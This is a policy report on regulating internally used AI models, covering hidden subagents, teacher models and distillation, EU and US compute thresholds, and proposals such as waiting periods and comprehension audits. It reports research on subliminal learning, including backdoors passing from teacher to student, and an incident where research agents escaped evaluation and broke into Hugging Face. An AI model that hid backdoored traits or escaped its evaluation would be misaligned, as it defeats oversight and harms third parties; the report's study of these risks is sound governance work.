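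Companies reuse components across products. When Cognition announced SWE-grep, it already planned to use the model in Devin, other existing tools and future products. Bhakta's *WarpGrep* announced a similar search subagent, inspired by SWE-grep, that customers could connect to Claude Code, Codex or any other coding agent. A safety test in one product may reveal little about the same component in another, where the main agent might have wider permissions or different safeguards.

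Products can also change without an obvious new release. For example, the model behind Explore depends on how the customer connects. Kwon and Casper say that commercial products have stable boundaries, whereas internal systems call one another and are hard to separate. They argue that no single checkpoint can capture the combined risk of such internal systems. Subagents create some of the same difficulty in commercial products, so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest.

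Testing the whole product is probably enough for a narrow component such as SWE-grep, if the company repeats the test before using the component in another product. A hidden general-purpose model needs its own assessment, because it may have dangerous abilities that the first product never uses but the next one does. The product's system card should also name the model, so outsiders can recognize it if it appears in another product.

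## Teacher models: distillation without release

Unlike a hidden subagent, which helps answer customers, a teacher model has usually finished its work before customers get the product. The product runs on a different model, so customers never use the teacher, even though it can determine much of how the product behaves.

### How distillation works

A developer that wants to build a small model with the help of a large one usually works like this:

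1. It trains the large model, the teacher.
2. It gives the teacher many prompts and collects the answers, or records how likely the teacher rates each possible next token.
3. It filters out poor or unwanted material.
4. It trains the small model, the student, to reproduce the answers or match the probabilities.
5. It releases the student.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its text because they also cover the words it did not choose. Getting all the probabilities normally requires direct access to the teacher, so outsiders mostly work with text.

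In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview on Hugging Face, the student learns faster this way than through reinforcement learning, because it gets feedback on each token instead of one reward for a whole attempt. Qwen3's developers report that on-policy distillation needs about a tenth of the processor hours that reinforcement learning does.

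Developers keep a large model as a teacher mainly because it is expensive to run. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists cheaper and faster answers among the advantages of distillation, along with models small enough to run on a user's own device. A developer might also keep a teacher in-house because it isn't good or safe enough to sell, or because competitors who bought access could distill it themselves.

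### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed their teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token, compared with 17 billion for Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credits Behemoth with "substantial quality improvements" in Maverick.

Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced it, but Meta had already used it to help train a product, Maverick. Meta reused the predictions Behemoth made during its own training as targets for Maverick, and ran Behemoth separately only on data added for Maverick.

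Meta had planned to launch Behemoth that April. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the company had postponed it more than once, most recently to the fall. In July, Analytics India Magazine reported that teams had stopped testing the model after Meta announced its new superintelligence laboratory, and that a release was unlikely soon. Behemoth was still unreleased in April 2026, when Willison (2026) described another model, Muse Spark, as Meta's first release since Llama 4. A researcher's online notes, titled *Llama 4*, give poor performance as the reason Meta dropped Behemoth.

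If that is right, a model can be too weak to sell and still improve what a company sells.

### Specialist teachers in 2026

Many teacher models are now no larger than their students. Reinforcement learning in one field tends to erode skills in another, so laboratories train a separate expert for each field and then distill them into a single student model. The experts usually start from the same base model as the student.

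*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this process for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). NVIDIA used the same approach in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, which the developer combined into "one deployable model". The teachers' fields included safety, so the student learned some of its safe behavior from a model that the student's users never see.

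The shared base model affects both how the law treats these teachers and how much the student picks up from them.

### Whether supplying the student supplies the teacher

Under the state laws, releasing Maverick almost certainly does not count as deploying its teacher, Behemoth, because someone who downloads Maverick cannot run, modify or copy Behemoth. Maverick may give very similar answers, but that does not give its users access to Behemoth. A frontier model used only as a teacher is therefore in internal use, and the public gets no transparency report on it.

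The result changes if the developer gives another company access to the teacher. Gruber (2026) quotes a report by The Information that Apple has complete access to Google's Gemini in Apple's own data centers and can use it to make smaller models. According to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access*, Gemini's answers and reasoning become training data for those models. If the report is correct, Google has deployed that version of Gemini, because Apple is a third party using it for its own products. If Google had made the small models itself and given Apple only those, it would not have deployed the teacher.

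In the EU, specialist teacher models built on the same base model as their student would count as versions of the model on sale, because they come from the same large pre-training run. The provider's duties would cover them too.

A teacher with its own pre-training run, such as Behemoth, is harder to bring under the rules, and the developer has the better argument for treating it as a separate model from its student. The European Commission names distillation among the techniques that led it to read "model" so broadly, and a regulator could argue that distilling a student is further development of the teacher. But under the guidelines, a student with its own large pre-training run starts a new life cycle. The Commission also writes that a parent model used in distillation may or may not "coincide" with the student, which assumes that they can be two models.

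A regulator could also argue that the teacher was essential for providing the product. The Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market when that use is essential in this way. A teacher meets that test better than most research agents do, because the developer could not have made the same student without it. The developer can reply that it could have made a slightly worse student without the teacher, and that it could delete the teacher after training without affecting the service.

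Location is a further obstacle. If the teacher runs only in an American data center, the developer has probably not put a system containing it into service in the Union. The Act's rule on output used in the Union is also less helpful here than it was for research reports sent to European staff, because the developer uses the teacher's output as training data wherever it trains the student, and Europeans receive the student's output instead.

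### What counts towards the student's training compute

A student can still have heavy duties of its own. In the EU these depend largely on whether its training used more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, but it makes exceptions:

| Computation | Counts towards the EU's 10^25? |
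|---|---|
| The student's own training | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training existing weights that the student starts from | Yes |
| Training the teacher | No |

The total also includes the computation used to generate discarded data, so if the teacher writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. A developer could avoid counting synthetic data by publishing it, but competitors could then train on it for free.

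These rules apply only to the test for systemic risk. The Commission judges whether a student is a general-purpose model partly by a threshold of 10^23 operations, and for that threshold a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the student's parameters.

The guidelines do not mention a teacher that grades text instead of writing it. Grading contributes to the student's abilities, so the general rule seems to cover such a teacher.

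Counting the computation Behemoth used to produce Maverick's training targets could put Maverick above the EU threshold. The Commission's rough formula is six training operations per parameter per token. Meta's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Maverick saw about that many, its own training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, counting active parameters only, which is well below the threshold. Running Behemoth over the same text would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to put Maverick above it. But Behemoth's predictions mostly came from its own training run, and the teacher's training does not count. The guidelines don't explain how to treat computation that both trains the teacher and produces the student's targets.

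The state laws use a simpler rule, which counts the training behind any existing weights the student starts from and does not mention synthetic data. A developer that trains the student from scratch on the teacher's text has not modified the teacher, so the teacher's training does not count toward the total.

### A worked example

Suppose a large developer trains a teacher in the United States using 3 × 10^26 operations. The teacher has 2 × 10^11 active parameters and writes 10^13 tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token:

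2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 operations

The developer then trains a student from scratch on this and other data, using 5 × 10^25 operations, and sells it in Europe and the United States.

| What goes into the student's total | Operations | EU presumption (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 5.0 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Its own training and the teacher's data (EU method) | 5.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
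| The teacher's training as well | 3.54 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

In the EU, the student is above the threshold whether or not the developer counts the compute used to generate the training data. Counting it only changes the figure in the developer's notification to the Commission. Under the state laws, the student would be a frontier model only if the compute used to train the teacher counted, and it does not.

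The duties for each model are therefore:

| Duty | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification, risk assessment and incident reports | Probably none, unless the Commission shows that the developer placed it on the market | Yes |
| State transparency report | No, because the developer has not deployed it | No, because it is not a frontier model |
| Public framework under state law | Yes | No |
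| Confidential internal-use summary | Yes, for any assessment of catastrophic risk | No |
| State report of a critical safety incident | Yes | No |

State law doesn't require a transparency report for either model, because the teacher never leaves the company and the student is too small. The public would have to rely on the developer's general framework and whatever it chose to publish about the student.

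The EU result depends on how much data the teacher generates. If the student's own training took 8 × 10^24 operations, generating the teacher's data would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold. With a tenth as much data, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24, and the Act would not presume systemic risk. A developer could therefore put most of its computation into a teacher it keeps in-house and release a student below the threshold.

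In the EU, a model whose abilities match those of the most advanced models belongs to the systemic-risk class even if its training used little compute, and the Commission can add other models to the class. The states' definition of a frontier model doesn't include a test of ability.

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward a student would overstate what the student can do. A tiny phone model whose teacher was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would look like one of the most powerful models in the world. If the teacher had ten students, each would get the full amount, so the total would be nearly useless for telling students apart. Excluding the teacher's training, however, understates what a good student can do.

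### The clause that New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the computing for the student cost more than $5 million. The student's own computing did not have to reach 10^26 operations.

The student in the example would easily have met that test. Its training would take about 28 million chip-hours, based on the Commission's figures for the speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. That would cost more than $5 million at any price above 18 cents per chip-hour.

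In March 2026, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the clause. It replaced the first text with a definition that, like California's, depends on the model's own training and does not mention distillation. Several law-firm pages still describe the old text, so a company that relies on them may think its student model is covered when it isn't.

The old clause reflected the fact that a student's abilities depend on its teacher as well as on its own computing budget. But it would have been hard to apply, because developers often mix data from several models with ordinary text, some of which other AI models wrote. Regulators would have had to decide how much of a student's training must come from a frontier model before the student counts as distilled. The $5 million threshold would also have covered some fairly modest projects. Still, with the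 clause removed, no state rule takes account of the link between teacher and student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud's team told a teacher to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists didn't mention cats, but a student trained on them sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and the team also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

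More serious traits can pass the same way. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers have also transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Their mathematical explanation was that training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's if both started from the same weights, almost regardless of what the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that models with the same starting weights turn a given bias into the same small shifts in output, so the student can learn the bias from those shifts.

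Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small models, mostly with about 160 million parameters. They trained students on a biased teacher's numbers and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
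|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without one. In one exception, a run with different starting weights and data order, the preference rose by 61 points.

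Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text. They screened out the target animal and associated words, but the preference still passed to the student. A few hundred texts, reused many times, had about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000. When they also removed the names of ten animals from the training signal, including plurals and capitalized forms, the effect fell sharply but did not disappear.

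Many laboratories now use this combination of on-policy distillation and a teacher that shares the student's base model. The experiments used tiny models and harmless preferences that researchers had planted, so they don't show how often a real teacher passes on a serious fault. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network, but Tang and colleagues found the effect when they trained the whole network.

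In a study by the company CTGT, an unwanted trait did not transfer. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained students on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to China than on comparable questions, but the students were no more censored than their American base model. This fits the other results, since the teacher and students had different base models. CTGT offers its own finance model, so it has an interest in showing that distillation is safe.

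### Is it enough to assess the student?

There is a reasonable case for testing only the student, because it is the model people use. A test that can detect a dangerous ability works regardless of where the student got that ability, and a fault the student does not inherit does not reach customers.

Testers mostly find the faults they look for, and a backdoor may never appear in a test that lacks its trigger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's known fault may miss part of what the student learned. A developer that knows what was wrong with the teacher can at least test the student for that fault and similar ones.

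Inspecting the training data is a weak substitute. Filters can remove dangerous instructions or false claims, but the number lists in these experiments contained nothing objectionable.

Testing the teacher also has limits. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed the same preference in different places. When the preference came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of that bias. They concluded that understanding what a teacher passes on requires looking at its training data as well as its behavior.

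A separate check of the teacher is most needed when teacher and student share a base model. The argument that EU law covers the teacher is also strongest in that case, because both models come from one pre-training run. The state laws do not require the student's transparency report to name its teachers or describe their faults. A short account of which models taught the student, and what the developer found when it tested them, would help outsiders without revealing how to build either model.

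A developer also learns little about the teacher's own dangers by testing the student. Someone could steal the teacher's weights, or staff could give it other work inside the company. A developer that treated the teacher as just another data source might overlook both risks.

### Distillation by outsiders

A competitor can also distill a model through a paid interface. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* described Chinese labs as a growing group of customers seeking to extract GPT-6 Astra's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model distilled this way may copy the original's abilities without its safety measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's defenses, which include training its models to resist extraction and detecting coordinated campaigns.

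The teacher in these cases is already deployed, so the open question is who is responsible for the student. Under the EU AI Act, the company that develops the student and places it on the market is normally responsible. That company should count the computation used to generate the private answers it bought, but it probably doesn't know how many parameters the teacher uses. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent and expects providers to document their assumptions. Under the state laws, a student trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, and the teacher's developer has no duties for a model that somebody else trained.

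## Proposals to attach duties to internal use, training or capability

Most public duties do not apply to a teacher model that stays inside its company, because they start only when the developer supplies the model to somebody else. Several proposals would make duties start earlier, either when training begins, when the company first uses the model, or when the model gains certain capabilities.

### SB 1047: any use beyond training and testing

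At the end of August 2024, the California Legislature passed such a rule, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to models made by fine-tuning one of these on a large scale.

Before training began, the developer had to set up protections against theft and misuse of the model, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions if necessary. The protocol had to explain how the developer's tests dealt with the risk that the model could "create another covered model" in a way that led to catastrophe.

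More duties began before the developer put the model to any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model". (Use to comply with the law was also exempt.) Making the model available for commercial or public use had the same effect. The developer then had to:

- assess whether the model could cause or help cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon
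- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not use the model this way or release it. The developer had to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using the model this way.

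This wording works well when the users are agents, because the duties depended on what the developer used the model for, regardless of whether a person or a program sent the requests. The exemption covered only work on "the" covered model. A developer could test model A freely, but the duties began if A wrote training code for model B. The word "exclusively" also meant that a developer couldn't count useful research as a test just because the research revealed something about the model.

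SB 1047 would also have been easier to apply to the Hugging Face break-in than SB 53 was. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a critical failure of technical controls if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Its duty to make a model's actions traceable is also relevant, because Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible when it disclosed the attack.

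Other parts of the bill were still written for a released model. For example, a developer had to keep its safety protocol for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. That period doesn't fit a model used only in-house, and Illinois's later rule on audit reports has the same problem.

Newsom argued that size and cost were the wrong test, because a small model could be just as dangerous and the bill ignored whether companies used a model in high-risk settings. SB 53, which California passed a year later, still treats a company as a frontier developer from the start of training. But it replaced the duty to assess a model before internal use with a duty for the company to describe and follow its own approach.

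### Four federal bills

None of the federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and bar them from deploying an advanced model if they refused. Kwon and Casper found that the bill defines "deploy" to cover only release or access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop a company's own agents from using the model.

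Three more proposals followed in 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main trigger | Does use by research agents meet it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Access outside the developer's custody | No | A ban on deployment unless the developer takes part in testing |
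| FRONTIER Act | The size of the developer | Possibly, through audits and ongoing assessments | Model cards, audits, incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | No | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Several, including growth in capabilities | Probably | Evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on growth |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July, with Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties varied with the developer's size. A model card normally comes with a release, but an audit of the whole company could include its research agents. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets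 no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter about releases, which would require approval, but a company would not need approval for a model that only its own agents use. This could even encourage companies to keep their best models in-house for longer. The government's power to block dangerous models would help only if it extended to internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the proposal best suited to automated research. Government evaluators inside a company could examine its research models whether or not it planned to sell them. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the Hugging Face break-in seems to be an example. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the current pace companies could build several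 new models in that time.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes them at length. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.

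Under the fourth principle, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to draw a line between two extremes. At one extreme, models do routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have at AI companies for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

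Anthropic has promised a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate, though it is much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic held before it used Mythos Preview widely.

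Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

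The gain is modest because, as Gould and Bostock point out, a company can continue its research during the wait with the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer, and has more faith in limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed starting the 60 days only when the public gets the model. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the argument is that letting the public use a powerful model is risky, but less so than letting it build its successor, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model publicly should not let it build the next one.

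Patel's version would restore the public date that internal use lacks, and outsiders could study the model before it was used to develop the next one. But it would also pressure companies to release dangerous models. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had to either give up using Mythos Preview for research on more capable models or release it to people who might misuse its hacking abilities.

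### Sacks's objection

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for instance by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Sacks had already argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

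There is some reason to be suspicious of rules that AI companies write. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already are.

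The waiting period is a less convincing example of capture. If regulators compared a new model with the best in the industry, the wait would mainly bind the leading company, and smaller rivals could carry on. If they compared it with the company's own previous model, the wait would bind every frontier developer. Evaluators and audits are a better example because large companies can afford them more easily. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that a government could also use badly designed controls to slow every company except a favored one.

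In his essay, Amodei answers Sacks's earlier argument about liability. He wants regulation in addition to liability and says that complying with new AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says companies' incentives are not aligned well enough for it to work alone.

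Liability seems especially weak for automated research. If agents introduce a flaw into training code, the flaw might harm somebody only after several more generations of models, and the victim would struggle to trace the harm back to it. Liability works better after a break-in, because there is soon an identifiable victim.

### Outside evaluation before internal use

In a September paper, Chan and colleagues, who include scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, ask policymakers to consider requiring independent evaluation of AI systems before internal deployment. Another option is to place auditors or supervisors inside companies, as US regulators do with nuclear plants and large banks. Chan and colleagues think such requirements are most justified for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold.

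They also call for standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving and where companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions. The reports could cover how a company decides whether to broaden a model's internal deployment. That would help fill a gap in the state laws, which don't define "extensively".

An evaluation before first use would cover research agents, and would also cover a teacher model if generating training data counts as internal deployment. But a model might change soon after its evaluation, as Mythos Preview did after its 24-hour review. Evaluators would need to return after major changes or stay at the company, as the embedded auditors would.

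### Testing whether staff understand the research

In October, Bodkin and colleagues proposed what they call comprehension audits, which examine the people responsible for research instead of the model. They observe that governance requirements tied to public deployment do not address the risks of automated research. Their audit works like this:

1. An independent auditor chooses a completed piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method.
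2. The people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis.
3. The auditor grades them. They must understand the design and process deeply and know the main findings well, but need not explain the inner workings of a model better than the field currently can.
4. If they fail, they must pause development of that work, and any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem.

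After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible, even if hundreds of agents did it. If agents started the work and nobody could explain it, the team would presumably fail the audit, which gives companies a reason to keep a person in charge.

Bodkin and colleagues support their concern with data from leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown while human reviewers comment less on each line. Fewer comments do not prove that reviewers understand less, and the projects are not frontier laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime that requires proof of understanding before development can continue, so there is little evidence of how well one would work.

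A comprehension audit could also miss a flaw that passes through distillation. A team might understand exactly how its teacher model produced lists of numbers and how the student model learned from them, yet not know that the student had picked up a hidden preference. That flaw lies in the models' inner workings, which the audit requires the team to understand least.

### Four kinds of disclosure

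Charnock and colleagues focus on what developers should reveal. They divide the information into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** test scores and how internal models relate to public ones.
- **Usage:** what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** monitoring and other safeguards, and attempts to defeat them.
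- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits and how it responds to incidents.

The first category includes the share of internal inference (running models, as opposed to training them) that goes to internally deployed models. A rising share could show outsiders that a company is automating its research. But the paper contrasts these models with "public models", even though its definition of internally deployed models includes ones the company also sells. The figure would be useful only if companies separately reported how much inference goes to models that nobody outside the company can use.

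The figure would be an average over the month before publication. If a company published every three months, it could run thousands of research agents in the first two months, run only a few in the third, and report the low figure. Averaging over the whole period would solve this.

The question about related models is the most useful one for teacher models because it covers whether one model is a distilled or fine-tuned version of another. Neither the state transparency reports nor the confidential summaries are specifically required to include that information.

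### How the triggers compare

The table applies each trigger to research agents (b), a hidden subagent (c) and a teacher model (d). It describes the rules as proposed, and a trigger marked "starts" may lead only to light duties.

| Trigger | Does it start in (b), (c) and (d)? | How a developer could avoid it | Can an outsider check? | Burden on ordinary research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | Yes, if the model is large enough | Train below the threshold | Partly, from computing records | Low, since few models qualify |
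| Use beyond training and testing | Yes in all three, if the model is covered | Call the work evaluation | Only with internal logs | Moderate: an assessment before real use |
| Helping to build the next model | (b) yes, (c) usually no, (d) if the student is a frontier model | Call the work safety research | Only with internal logs | High: no capability research with the newest model for weeks |
| Reaching a level of capability | Yes in all three, once tests detect it | Test models separately or weakly | Only with access to the model | Low below the level, potentially high above it |
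| Release or sale | (b) no, (c) probably, (d) no | Keep the model in-house | Usually | Very low |

#### Training

Compute thresholds give the earliest warning and do not depend on who uses the model. SB 1047 would also have required data center operators to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, which would have created a record outside the developer. That record would have left out developers that own their data centers, because they are not their own customers.

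A compute threshold can still miss a distilled student model. In the earlier worked example, a threshold of 10^26 operations covers the teacher but not the student, even if the student is nearly as capable. SB 1047 would also have missed the student, because its rules on derivatives applied only to copies of a covered model.

#### Use beyond testing

SB 1047's second trigger covers the three situations best, but the Hugging Face break-in shows a gap in it. OpenAI was evaluating its research model when the agents escaped. If OpenAI had only trained and tested that model, the duties tied to use would not have begun, although those that started before training would have applied.

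A few OpenAI staff also used the model for internal research, which would have triggered the duties unless the research was only about the model itself. A rule on use therefore needs a separate rule requiring safeguards such as isolation and monitoring for dangerous tests.

#### Helping to build the next model

The waiting period is aimed directly at the research pipeline, but a developer might avoid it by using a model before training ends. Anthropic's promise covers the first 14 days "after training". Read literally, it would not stop agents from using an unfinished version, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview, though such use would defeat the purpose of the promise.

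The same gap exists for teacher models, which are used to train other models. Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth to train Maverick before Behemoth was finished, so a rule triggered by the end of Behemoth's training would have taken effect too late. The rule would work better if it covered any version significantly more capable than the last approved one.

Developers could also disagree with regulators about the purpose of the work. Better training code can make a model both safer and more capable, so an agent that wrote it could be doing safety or capability research. An evaluator with access to job records could at least check which model did the work. OpenAI's Control Room already tracks every research job that runs a model, so keeping such records seems technically feasible.

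#### Capability

A capability trigger is attractive because the danger depends on what a model can do. It could cover a powerful student model, whatever its training cost. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one on the same day as Amodei's essay. The proposal would set shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and require laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

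Under a capability trigger, someone has to decide when a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress, but METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. Duties tied to capability can therefore start months late, even at a company that measures its progress and lets outsiders check.

Teams of agents make the decision harder, because a team might exceed the level even when each of its models stays below it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote a researcher who doubted that anyone could define a good red line and said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

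#### Release

A release trigger is the easiest to check and the least burdensome, but its main failure is that it misses models that are never meant for release. OpenAI never intended to release its research model, so the MONITOR Act's approval rule would not have applied before or after the break-in.

### The case for keeping market placement as the trigger

One argument for starting duties when a model goes on the market is legal certainty. A company can prove a sale with a contract, but it may be unable to say when an experiment became regular use. Officials could then punish the company for missing a deadline that nobody could have identified in advance.

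This argument is good for ordinary sales but weaker for the cases in this report. It is already unclear whether the EU's market trigger covers a research model that runs in an American data center and sends reports to European staff. Regular reporting also avoids the problem, because reports are due at set intervals. Charnock and colleagues, for example, suggest reporting test scores after a major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

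Freedom of research is a more serious concern. If scientists need permission to try a new model on a real problem, they will try fewer ideas, and officials will have power over what scientists study. Regulators may also act on weak evidence. A later California Assembly analysis quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, though waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

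The burden depends heavily on which duty the trigger starts. A company can easily tell a regulator that a model exists, but it could lose its lead during a 90-day wait. It would make sense to start light duties at training or first use and reserve waiting periods and approvals for the most capable models. A threshold like SB 1047's $100 million would leave nearly all university research outside the rules. Safety researchers at the largest companies would still need an exemption, because they often have to study the newest model.

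Companies also worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal models could reveal a new training run long before release. News that a company had moved computing power to internal research could also push its competitors to do the same. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, and publishing relative figures instead of exact amounts. These measures would protect most secrets from competitors unless the regulator leaked them, so a new office would need strong security before collecting such information.

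Regulators also have limited capacity. METR needed eleven weeks to study the pace of research at one developer, Anthropic. If every developer reported every internal model, officials might miss the important ones. A release trigger gives them fewer models to examine.

A regulator that looks only at released models saves time but misses some of the most capable ones. Chan and colleagues suggest focusing on the few companies at the frontier, which would reduce the work without creating that gap. Amodei would also let licensed outside organizations do some of the testing. These evaluators would need enough access and independence to challenge the companies, and there may not be enough of them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so an early test of outside evaluation is close.
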